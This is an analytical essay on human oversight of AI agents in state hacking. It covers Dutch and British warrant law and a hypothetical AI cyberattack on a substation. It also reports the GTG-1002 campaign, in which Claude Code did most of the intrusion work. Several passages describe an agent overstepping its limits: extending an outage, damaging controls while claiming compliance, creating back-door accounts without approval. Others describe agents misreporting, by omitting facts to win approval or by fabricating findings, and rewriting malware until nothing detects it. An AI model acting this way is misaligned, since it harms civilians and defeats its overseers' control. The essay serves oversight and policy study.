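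Another provision comes closer to reserving work for a human operator, because it requires the head of the service to designate the only staff who may carry out a break-in. This could mean that a designated person must make every entry, or only that one must start the agent and supervise it. The text does not rule out the second reading, which is more convenient for the services. If the agent concluded that a supplier deserved its own investigation, however, a person would have to be involved in that decision, because the draft forbids starting an investigation solely on automated results.

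None of this is in force. The temporary act expires in mid-2028, and TIB expects the new law that summer.

### British warrants for a group of targets

British law calls hacking "equipment interference". Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency applies for a warrant and a secretary of state decides whether the hack is necessary and proportionate. Except in urgent cases, a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve that decision before the warrant is issued. The warrant normally lasts six months.

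A warrant can cover the equipment of a single organisation, of a group of people with a common purpose, or of several organisations if the hacking serves a single operation. For a group or several organisations, it must name or describe as many of them as is reasonably practicable. It must also describe the types of equipment and the conduct it permits.

The secretary of state, or a senior official acting on their behalf, can add names to these broader warrants later if the addition is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner normally learns of the addition afterwards and does not have to approve it. In urgent cases a senior person in the agency can add the name, and an official designated by the secretary of state must then decide within three working days whether to approve the change. A warrant that covers only one organisation cannot take extra names, so an agency that expects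 to move through several companies' networks has a good reason to ask for a broader warrant at the start.

Campaigners have long objected that broad warrants let officials choose the victims. In January 2021 the High Court agreed with Privacy International, a campaign group, that an older statute did not allow ministers to authorise interference with a whole class of property. The ruling did not end group warrants, because the 2016 act expressly permits them. The objection is still valid for software agents, since an agency with a warrant covering "companies that maintain the group's servers" could let software decide which companies fit.

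### A password for a supplier's server

Suppose a service has permission to hack a foreign military unit that attacks its country's networks. While copying the unit's files, the service's agent finds an administrator's password for a server in a third country. The server's address belongs to a company that supplies the unit with software. The unit may rent the server for its own backups, or the company may use it for all its customers. None of the service's existing permissions names the company.

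| Law | The unit rents the server | The company runs it for all its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch act of 2017 | Stop unless the permission already covers the server | Stop; the minister and TIB must approve |
| Dutch act of 2024 | Proceed, and notify the CTIVD at once | Stop; the minister and TIB must approve |
| Dutch draft of 2026 | Proceed; copying is allowed if the existing permission covers it | Stop; the minister or a delegate can approve entry, but copying normally needs outside review |
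| British warrant for the unit alone | Proceed if the warrant covers this type of equipment | Stop; the agency needs a new warrant |
| British warrant for several organisations in one operation | Proceed if the warrant covers this type of equipment | Stop until the secretary of state or an official adds the company |

The agent can read the password but probably cannot tell who uses the server until it has logged in, and by then it may have entered unlawfully. It could look for clues from outside, but under Dutch law the service needs permission for exploration too. It is safer to search the unit's own files, which the agent already has permission to read, for a rental contract or a backup schedule. If it finds neither, it should stop and ask the operator. The operator cannot approve entry to the company's server either, but can send the request to someone who can.

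A government lawyer might be able to argue against the stop if the company's server were the only way to reach more of the unit's machines. Dutch law lets the services reach a target through a third party's computer, and a British warrant also authorises conduct necessary to carry out what it expressly permits. But the agent is already inside the unit's network, and if the aim is to collect the company's files, the company has become a source of intelligence in its own right. The British code of practice on equipment interference treats deliberately hacking someone who is not a target as intended intrusion, which the agency must justify separately, and TIB takes a similar approach to non-targets.

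### Whether entering the server breaches sovereignty

Permission from a Dutch or British minister is not consent from the country where the server is located. That country may have no dispute with either government and may not know that the operation uses a server on its territory. American officials faced the same problem with servers in Germany before Operation Glowing Symphony.

In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, set out the government's position, saying he was not persuaded that international law has a specific rule on sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervention. That ban covers coercion in matters a state may decide for itself. Copying files from a company's server coerces nobody, so on this view the login breaks no rule on sovereignty or intervention.

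The Dutch government took the opposite position in 2019. It regards respect for sovereignty as an obligation in its own right, but accepts that the exact limits are unsettled. It broadly follows the Tallinn Manual, under which a violation depends on the harm to the other state's territory and interference with its government's functions. A quiet login that damages nothing probably stays below that threshold. If the agent crashed the server and the company had to replace it, the Netherlands could have broken a rule it recognises.

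Other states would object earlier. France holds that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by another state may breach its sovereignty. The African Union's common position of 2024 goes further and treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory as unlawful. Under that position, if the server were in Kenya, the login would be unlawful whatever the agent did next.

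Defenders of the login can reply that states constantly spy on one another and seldom call it illegal. That fairly describes how states treat rivals, but the argument is weaker for a country that is not the target and whose company merely sold some software. Such a country may be silent only because it never found out.

None of TIB's five tests deals directly with the third country's rights, so the minister is the person most likely to consider those rights. Under the Dutch draft, the interior and defence ministers must consult the foreign minister before they set the services' four-year programme of investigations, but the articles on hacking do not require them to do so before an individual break-in. If the minister has delegated the decision on entry, an official inside the service could approve the login to the company's server without any diplomat knowing.

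## A hypothetical attack on a power supply and what ethics asks

Dutch and British ministers approve hacks because statutes require them to, but either country's parliament could change the statutes to let software decide. Whether it should is an ethical question. Philosophers have mostly discussed it with killer robots in mind, so their arguments need testing on a cyber operation, which can kill people without targeting anyone.

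Suppose two countries are at war (the numbers in this example are invented). One of them wants to fly aircraft at two in the morning past an air-defence radar that has no generator. A commander authorises an AI agent to cut the radar's power by opening the breakers at the substation that supplies it, and to close them after two hours. The substation also supplies 40,000 homes and a hospital with eight hours of backup power. A legal adviser has concluded that a two-hour outage would not cause excessive civilian harm. Once inside the control system, the agent finds that it could lock out the grid company's engineers and keep the power off for a day, long enough for a second wave of aircraft.

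After a two-hour outage, the hospital would still have six hours of backup power. In a day-long outage, it would have no power for the last sixteen hours. People in some of the homes probably depend on oxygen machines, whose batteries might last two hours but not twenty-four.

### Weighing the radar against the patients

The commander has to predict the harm and then decide how much harm the military gain would justify. The prediction depends on how long the generators will run, whether a fuel lorry can get through and how many patients would die if it can't. An agent may well predict this better than any officer. But more data won't establish how many deaths a second wave of aircraft would justify, and later events can't prove the answer right. The claim that proportionality needs moral judgement is therefore much stronger for this decision than for the prediction.

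A defender of the agent could reply that the commander can make the moral decision beforehand, for instance by forbidding any outage that the agent expects to kill more than a certain number of people. But a feature that favours an action in one case can count against it in another, a view that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adopts from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. For example, an outage at night interrupts fewer operations at the hospital, which is a reason to choose the night. During a January freeze, however, homes most need heating at night.

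Baum and colleagues conclude that nobody can write a complete set of rules for an agent, but that people can give it priorities, limits and conditions for handing a decision back. They are writing about AI agents in general, and their main example is an agent that handles a researcher's email. Applied here, their view supports letting the agent carry out the two-hour outage that the commander has weighed, but requiring it to ask before extending the outage to a day, since nobody has weighed an outage that long.

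### Who answers for the deaths

Suppose the agent extends the outage without asking, the hospital's backup runs out, and three patients die. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime. The developers built the agent to choose its own steps and may have warned that it could surprise its users. The commander ordered an outage of only two hours. The agent cannot be punished. Sparrow thinks that fighting justly requires someone who can fairly answer for the killing, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong because nobody can fairly answer for the deaths they cause.

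This problem, the "responsibility gap", has several parts. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with swarms of robots, distinguishes four:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves the blame for the three deaths.
- **Moral accountability:** nobody can explain to the families why the power stayed off.
- **Public accountability:** citizens get no explanation from the armed forces or the government.
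- **Active responsibility:** before the deaths, nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent them.

An operator who supervises the attack in name only does not close any of these gaps. If the screen shows only that the radar is still off, the operator has no reason to think about the hospital.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) dismisses the responsibility gap as a "mirage". It argues that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design and operate the system. This rules out blaming the agent, but it doesn't show that the developers or the commander did anything blameworthy, and Sparrow doubts that they did. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, find that users, toolmakers and the companies that make the models share responsibility for hacking agents. The commander's share would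 presumably be larger if testing had shown that the agent tended to exceed its limits.

Baum and colleagues propose a way to close the accountability gap without blaming someone who was not at fault. They call it strict moral answerability: the person who delegated the task owes others an explanation, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. The commander would have to explain to the families why the order relied on the agent to restore the power. That seems right, although Sparrow wants more than an explanation. They also think that finding someone to blame matters less than closing the "control gap" by building systems with an acceptable level of risk, which is the only one of these remedies that could have saved the patients.

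*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The committee could hold a closed session to question the officials who reviewed the weapon's use, and could publish a redacted finding. Malik and colleagues examined six existing oversight bodies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Even a committee with full powers might first hear of the attack on the substation after the power had come back, when it could demand an explanation for the deaths but could no longer prevent them.

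### Command responsibility

Criminal law can hold a military commander liable for subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or report them to the authorities. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Buchan and Tsagourias, who would treat an autonomous cyber weapon as a kind of subordinate, examine how each condition could apply to software.

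Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish. A commander who can watch the agent and switch it off has that ability. But the blackout might cut the operator's network link to the agent, and Buchan and Tsagourias think control is doubtful when a commander cannot communicate with the weapon.

Buchan and Tsagourias also distinguish between a weapon that carries out its order differently than instructed, which can remain under effective control, and a rogue weapon that pursues a goal outside the commander's framework. If the agent kept the power off because a longer outage served the mission against the radar, the commander could still be liable. If it kept the power off for its own purpose, command responsibility would not apply, so the commander could escape liability for the more alarming behaviour. They add that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that nobody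 has tested or can reliably predict, but it is unclear how a court could use command responsibility to enforce that standard once effective control is lost.

The second condition concerns knowledge. Courts may not accept that a commander who knows what an agent can do should have known what it would do. Malik and colleagues warn that the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber rejected a similar argument in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. The chamber refused to accept negligence as a basis for liability and held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". To be liable, Blaškić needed to have had information that put him on notice of crimes. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard goes further, and Buchan and Tsagourias read it as a duty to seek out information. But Malik and colleagues point out that an agent may act so fast that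 no warning reaches anyone before the harm occurs.

The agent's speed is less of a problem at the substation. The agent might need only a second to lock out the engineers, but the hospital's backup would last six hours after the power should have returned. The commander would presumably be watching the radar and notice that it was still off. Failing to ask why would be hard to excuse under the Rome Statute, and the narrower test might also apply once the operator had reported that the agent was extending the outage.

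The commander would then have to restore the power. If the commander can't reach the agent, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that it may be necessary and reasonable to tell the enemy that a cyber weapon is on its network and may commit a crime. A warning would sacrifice surprise but might give the hospital time to find fuel or move its patients.

There also has to be a crime for the commander to answer for. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a wrongful act by the software can be enough, even though the software has no guilty mind. Their argument is easier to accept for a direct attack on civilians than for the attack on the substation. The Rome Statute defines the crime of causing excessive civilian harm partly by the attacker's knowledge that the harm will be clearly excessive. If no person knew this, a court might find that there was no crime.

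The state would still be responsible to other states, because under international law the conduct of its armed forces counts as its own. The government of the hospital's country might receive compensation as a result, but that wouldn't identify the person who should have stopped the outage.

### Dignity and the power to refuse

Some critics think a machine's decision wrongs its victims even if a person would have made the same one. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, said that people targeted by machines become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) explains the underlying idea that how someone is killed matters as well as whether they are killed.

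This argument is weaker here because the attack isn't aimed at the hospital's patients. The ICRC considers the concern most acute for weapons that target people directly, but also applies it to civilians at risk from attacks on other targets. The commander who approves the two-hour outage doesn't know the patients either and considers them only as a number, so if that is the objection, it applies to a human decision too.

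Sparrow later tested the dignity argument in *Robots and respect* and found that its strongest version works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely the means by which people kill, what respect requires depends largely on convention. In the two-hour outage, the agent is clearly a means. The argument has more force if the agent extends the outage on its own initiative, because no person chose the longer outage. Sparrow thinks convention is enough to justify a ban on autonomous weapons. Conventions can matter, as customs for treating the dead do, but societies have no comparable custom about who may switch off the electricity. Dignity is therefore a weak reason for requiring a human decision here, and answerability is a stronger one.

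A person's ability to refuse is a better reason to keep the decision with an operator. The ICRC notes that a person can decide not to attack even when the target fits the description, including for ethical reasons that go beyond whether the attack is lawful. An operator might delay the attack after learning at ten to two that the hospital has just admitted forty people from a train crash.

Replacing a team with an agent reduces the number of people who could refuse an order. Dozens of people were in the room for Operation Glowing Symphony, and any of them could have objected. If one operator and an agent did the same work, only one person could object. Sceptics can reply that soldiers seldom refuse orders, and that developers could train an agent to decline some of them. But even many copies of that agent would not replace the missing people, because the copies would probably all overlook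 the same thing.

### Operations that copy data or disable a machine

Suppose the agent only copies the grid company's wiring diagrams. There are probably no immediate deaths to weigh against a military gain, and the dignity argument hardly applies. Copying data may still call for a moral judgement about privacy, or about people who could suffer later. A stolen list of informants, for example, can lead to arrests or killings.

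The argument about answerability is weakened much less. If the agent crashes the grid company's network while copying the diagrams, the company's customers deserve an explanation, and so does the government of any third country that the agent passed through. The argument about refusal also still applies, because people may have good reasons to refuse to spy on a journalist or an ally.

The harm from disabling a machine depends on who relies on it. Stopping the substation would kill hospital patients who need its power. Corrupting the radar's own software would leave the homes and the hospital with power, so if it works, it is ethically much better than cutting the supply. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons that target people, but it notes that even cyber weapons can cause casualties.

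### If the agent predicts harm better than the operator

The main ethical argument for autonomous weapons is that they may do less harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital's backup fails early in 10 out of every 100 outages like this one. The agent reads the generator's fault log and catches nine of the ten failures in time, while a tired operator catches six. If a rule puts the operator in charge of watching the hospital, three more hospitals in every 100 outages lose power with patients on ventilators, and the patients' families would find it hard to accept that the rule had protected anyone's dignity.

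Much of this objection disappears if the rule requires approval for causing or prolonging harm but never for ending it. The agent could then restore the power as soon as it detected the generator failing. The commander would use the agent's prediction to decide whether the outage could last a day.

The rule could still lead to deaths on the attacker's side. If the operator takes twenty minutes to approve a short extension, the radar might come back on while the aircraft are within range. The commander could deal with this by approving an extension beforehand of up to, say, thirty minutes, as long as the hospital has at least five hours of backup power left. Extending the outage to a day would still need a new decision, and the commander would have hours to make it.

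It is also hard to verify that the agent predicts harm better than human operators do. In 2018 the ICRC said that claims of lower risk to civilians were contentious without supporting evidence. AI has improved enormously since then, but states rarely publish how well they predicted the harm from an attack, so there is little to compare an agent with. Even an agent that is more accurate on average could repeat the same mistake across many targets. If it misreads one model of generator, it will misread it at every hospital that owns one, whereas dozens of tired operators would make different errors.

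If an agent predicts better, ignoring it would be irresponsible. That is a reason to give the commander its forecast, but the forecast doesn't settle how many lives the second wave of aircraft is worth. The commander might also not examine the forecast properly, a separate problem that studies of human approval have measured.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" covers many of these concerns. The campaign group Article 36 and others brought it into the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

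The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can test this by asking what the system would do if the reasons or the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It usually gave the right answer, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

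An agent that closes the breakers at four o'clock only because its instructions give that time has a similar weakness. The commander limited the outage to two hours to keep the patients safe. If the generator failed after forty minutes, an agent that tracked this reason would restore the power at once, or at least ask. Baum and colleagues add that a system can respond well to immediate reasons but fail to track the broader plans and values behind them. An agent that extends the outage to a day to keep the radar off fails in this way.

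The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible. So nobody meets the condition if the developers know that the agent tends to exceed its limits but leave that to the armed forces, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the agent.

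On this account, an approval gate doesn't guarantee control, because the approver may have too little information or no real alternative. Control also doesn't require a decision just before the attack. The commander could control the two-hour outage through an order given the previous afternoon, provided that the agent responds to the right reasons and the commander understands the agent. An operation under meaningful human control can still be wrong. A commander who wanted the patients to die, and used an agent that reliably carried out that aim, would have such control and would be guilty of a crime.

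The definition doesn't specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them, so it is more useful for finding faults in an arrangement than for certifying one. It still helps explain why the two-hour order could be acceptable without an operator approving each command, and why the longer outage would not be.

The degree of human control could also vary with the context, for both humanitarian and military reasons. An agent in an isolated network with an easily recognised target might need little supervision, while one in a network that civilians share would need much more. At the substation, the operator could be on the loop while the agent maps the network and in the loop when it opens the breakers. This is more practical than one standard for every operation, but the context can change before the operator adjusts the supervision. For example, the agent could discover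 during the low-risk mapping phase that it can lock out the engineers. Stricter control should therefore depend on the effect an action could have, rather than on the phase of the operation.

### Agents that interpret their own orders

All of these arrangements rely on the agent recognising when it has reached a limit. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that human control fails at this point. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic is concerned with agents that combine battlefield data or manage operations in lethal settings. These agents are useful because they take initiative, interpret information and orders, break a goal into smaller ones, and update their memory. The same abilities let them take over decisions that people used to make. Even if developers write explicit rules for when the agent must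 consult a person, a language model may have to interpret those rules.

At the substation, the commander might order the agent to ask before it "extends the outage". The agent could then damage the breaker controls to stop the engineers from interfering, and reason that it hasn't extended the outage because it still intends to restore the power at four. But the damaged controls wouldn't work at four, and the hospital would remain without power, just as if the agent had ignored the order.

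Davidovic doesn't think a final human approval solves this. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out an alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the police's omission explains the mistake. The agent could likewise report that the hospital "has backup power", leave out that it lasts eight hours, and get approval for a day-long power cut. Davidovic calls such approval "window-dressing", and it serves none of the purposes she lists for human judgement: safety, responsibility, dignity and stable institutions.

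Davidovic's argument is strongest when an agent has assembled its picture from thousands of sources that no person could check, and weaker when a decision depends on a few facts. A prosecutor can ask whether the accused has an alibi, and a commander can ask how long the generators will run and have an analyst confirm the answer from another source. In the hypothetical case, the commander already knew they would run for eight hours. The two-hour outage also passes Davidovic's minimum test, that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation for what happened.

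Davidovic argues that the judgement people exercise when they test the agent is too remote to explain a particular outcome, and that real-time supervision fast enough to keep up with the agent would itself need AI. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) similarly argues that the abilities of military agents create control failures that earlier military automation did not have. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and instead recommends more rigorous testing, limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and safeguards that do not rely on a language model to interpret them.

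For the substation, such a safeguard could be a separate script, which the agent cannot edit, that closes the breakers at four o'clock. The script would need its own connection to the substation and its own power supply. Otherwise, an operator who shut down the agent at three would leave the breakers open, and the hospital would stay on its generators until the engineers regained access.

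## GTG-1002, a state espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into networks. Claude did most of the work, and people approved a few steps. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes each phase of the campaign, including the points at which Claude waited for human approval.

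The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it banned the group's accounts and notified affected organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In a shorter summary, Anthropic said that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

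GTG-1002's approval gates are evidence of what its operators found worth checking for their own purposes, since the group presumably did not choose them to satisfy Article 57 or a review board. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so a superior may have approved the targets beforehand without this appearing in the logs.

### Where people decided

Before the group attacked anyone, people built a software framework around Claude that split an intrusion into tasks, tracked progress and passed results from one step to the next. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest and most labour-intensive part of the system. The framework's builders presumably also decided where it would stop for human input.

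An operator then named a target, and Claude could investigate several organisations at once, listing hundreds of services and looking for weaknesses without further guidance.

Claude needed a human operator's approval to move from reconnaissance to exploitation. In Anthropic's example, Claude found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. It wrote an exploit, tested it and drafted a report, which an operator read before approving the break-in. Claude used "callback" responses to confirm that the exploit worked, which normally means that the victim's server had contacted a machine the attackers were watching before the operator gave approval. An operator worried about crashing the server or alerting its owner would have wanted the approval step to come before the test.

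Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems. Anthropic lists the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement among the decisions that people made. But in its description of this phase, people only reviewed the stolen credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems", while Claude tested logins against databases and internal services by itself. Trying a password on a machine is hard to separate from logging in, which Dutch law treats as hacking. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two accounts is that only a few machines needed approval.

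Anthropic does not explain who decided which systems were sensitive. If Claude did, the gate worked only when Claude recognised a system as sensitive. Davidovic sees the same weakness in rules that an agent has to interpret for itself.

People also chose what to take. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. An operator then read a summary and approved the final selection.

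| Decision | Who made it | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisation to enter | An operator | The operator named it |
| Which systems to scan and map | Claude | None reported |
| Which flaw to use, and how | Claude | Before the break-in but after the test |
| Which stolen passwords to try, and in what order | Claude | Only for particularly sensitive systems |
| Whether to create a lasting account | Claude | None reported |
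| Which data to take | An operator, from Claude's selection | After a summary by Claude |
| When to stop | Unknown | Anthropic cut the campaign short |

### What went ahead without approval

Claude chose the order in which it moved through a network. It worked out which password opened which service, mapped the connections and continued from there. The order hardly matters to a spy who wants as much as possible from one company, but it matters a great deal to an intelligence service that has permission to enter only some of the machines.

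In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude logged in with a stolen password, copied account details, identified the users with the most privileges and created a persistent user account as a back door. It then downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary before an operator reviewed anything. Claude may have been instructed earlier to create such accounts, but the example includes no approval for this one.

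Creating an account should require separate human approval because the account remains after the task ends. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 passed its access on to other teams for longer operations, so an account that Claude added during a theft may have given access to people who had never seen the original target list.

It is also unclear whether the operator approved taking the data before it left the victim's network. In the example, the download is the sixth step and the review comes after the ninth. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, treats the download as gathering files in one place and puts their removal after the approval. Even on that reading, some data left before approval, because Claude runs on servers outside the victim's network and had to read the records to sort them. The victim's secrets had therefore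 been exposed to a third party, Anthropic, before the operator chose what to keep.

### How many operations one person can supervise

For breaking in, Anthropic's example sets one to four hours of work by Claude against two to ten minutes of work by a person. Suppose that one operator does nothing but review agents that work side by side. The number of operations the operator can cover is then the agent's working time divided by the review time:

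- With one hour of agent work and a ten-minute review, 60 ÷ 10 = 6 operations.
- With two and a half hours and a six-minute review, roughly the middle of both ranges, 150 ÷ 6 = 25 operations.
- With four hours and a two-minute review, 240 ÷ 2 = 120 operations.

In the database theft example, the agents work for two to six hours and a review takes five to twenty minutes, so one operator could handle 6 to 72 operations. All these figures are upper limits because they assume that the operator takes no breaks and that the agents' reports arrive evenly spaced. If six agents finish together and each review takes ten minutes, the last report waits 50 minutes.

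GTG-1002 was probably near the bottom of the range. Klein thinks that one operator with the framework did work that would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Anthropic's estimate that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort supports this. If effort means working time, Claude did between four and nine hours of work for every human hour. Some of the human time went on choosing targets and setting up, so people may have spent less time on reviews than this ratio suggests.

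In principle, one person could have handled all 30 targets at once by giving each two minutes every hour or eight minutes every four hours. Anthropic has not published how many operators there were.

At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. If an agent takes three thousand actions between two reviews, a ten-minute review allows a fifth of a second for each action, too little time to check them individually. The operator therefore reads Claude's report and recommendation and decides from those whether to approve. Some approvals were no longer than "yes, continue", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

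A two-minute review is enough for some decisions, such as whether a list of engineers' passwords is worth having. In that time, an operator can't find out whether the server also carries a hospital's mail unless the agent's report mentions it, and an agent looking for valuable data may have no reason to mention it.

Running many operations also makes it harder to review each one carefully. With 25 operations, the operator has to recall a different network, country and set of limits every six minutes. Spending half an hour on one doubtful case means missing four other reviews, which leaves four agents idle. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six. In those nine hours, a fully occupied operator would make between 54 and 270 of these decisions, and the last ones would probably get less attention than the first.

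A government could instead work out first how long a proper check takes, then limit the number of operations each operator handles. If properly checking two and a half hours of an agent's work takes 30 minutes, one operator can supervise five operations. That would still be a large gain over doing the work by hand, though much smaller than the gain from supervising 25 or 120.

### Approvals based on unreliable summaries

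The operators were also approving reports that were often wrong. According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the group had to check every result carefully.

A review of two to ten minutes leaves little time for careful validation. The operators may have checked the results at other times, but then supervision took longer than the example suggests and one person could cover fewer operations. Otherwise, they approved steps based on claims nobody had checked. Either way, the figure of 120 operations looks unrealistic for the Claude models of 2025.

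Some false claims become obvious during the operation. A wrong password fails the first time Claude tries it, and anyone who opens worthless files can see that they are worthless. But if Claude reports that a supplier's server belongs to the target company, the login works just as it would on the target's own server, so nothing in the operation reveals the mistake. GTG-1002 may not have cared, but an agency with permission to enter only the target's systems could break the law without its operator seeing any sign of a problem. Experiments on human approval have measured how often reviewers miss errors like this.

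Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, raises the possibility in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that the false reports explain why the group succeeded against so few of its targets. Good defences at the targets would also explain it, as would Anthropic's closure of the accounts partway through.

By 2026 attackers had begun to automate the checking of their agents' findings. One criminal group in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had its agents' findings retested for working access before they went into a report. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers told its agents to require evidence for each suspected flaw. Such checks should weed out most of the passwords that don't work and make a short review more reliable. They do little to catch a server that belongs to someone other than the intended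 target, because a working login to that server would still pass.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Nearly everything public about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, and many security researchers were unimpressed by its report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have been in their networks. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders can already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the public. Everyone else is therefore unable to check Anthropic's account.

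An offensive security specialist quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that hardly any of the information in Anthropic's report was verifiable. The report didn't name the hacking tools. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic sells AI, so it does have an interest in how governments regulate its competitors. But if it had only wanted to advertise its model's power, it would hardly have stressed that the model invented results.

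Other critics doubted how autonomous the campaign was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, describes the campaign as a hybrid, with an AI coordinating the work under human direction. She finds the 90 per cent figure hard to accept because it is difficult to link complex phases of an attack without human validation. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thinks much of the story is plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, calls the attacks themselves trivial and thinks the new element was how far the AI directed their sequence.

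Anthropic's own description supports part of this criticism. It credits people with the main approvals, and Klein said the operation was not fully automatic. Anthropic also did not state what the percentage measures. The model could easily have issued more than 90 per cent of the commands, but its share of the working hours would be lower if they included the time spent building the framework. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a large error in the figure that best shows how little a person could have followed. Its summary had given the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, but the correct figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

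Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA, raised the most relevant objection for judging human control. She pointed out that outsiders did not know how often people had to intervene, where the model had made things up or how reliable its output was. The two worked examples are the best public evidence on these points, but Anthropic does not say how typical they are. The calculations above therefore show what such a ratio would mean, but are much weaker evidence of what GTG-1002 did.

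Several researchers doubted in 2025 that agents could yet carry out tasks with many steps without human help. The intrusions that Anthropic and Google documented in 2026 showed that they can.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would probably have used its own model, so she suspects that the hackers wanted to be noticed. If she is right, the group may place its human approval gates differently when it is trying to hide. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* offers the more ordinary explanation that many Chinese hacking groups work like businesses, attacking widely and selling what they find, and that automation saves them money. Such a business would also have little reason to pay for long reviews. The same article notes that Anthropic could discover the campaign only because the hackers used its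 model. Groups that run open models on their own machines leave no record with an AI provider, so the least supervised operations may be missing from the public evidence.

### State-linked operations in 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes another espionage group, GTG-20006, whose targeting and methods it considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts. According to Anthropic, a person made each targeting decision, while Claude ran commands in victims' networks, collected passwords and copied data.

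Other parts of GTG-20006's operation ran without human involvement. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens, which keep a user logged in, and continued copying files from victims' cloud storage. When security software recognised the group's malware, agents rewrote and retested it until nothing detected it. A person had set up this loop and mostly returned only to refine the instructions. GTG-1002 had required human approval before each theft, whereas GTG-20006's storage jobs would keep copying files after a single decision until somebody cancelled them.

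Even the claim about individual targeting needs qualifying. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it had prepared malware for their devices. It was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine. A person may well have chosen the companies, but which guests were exposed depended on who logged on.

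GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two undergraduates, is less clearly a state operation. Anthropic calls its work espionage and found that its collection matched state intelligence priorities, but does not name a government sponsor. Thirteen of its AI agents gathered public material, such as US military contract notices, on a schedule without human involvement. Its agents also scouted foreign governments' networks. The operators focused their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. They were most closely involved in the break-ins and left lower-risk work to the agents, though that unattended work included a search for zero-days that produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month.

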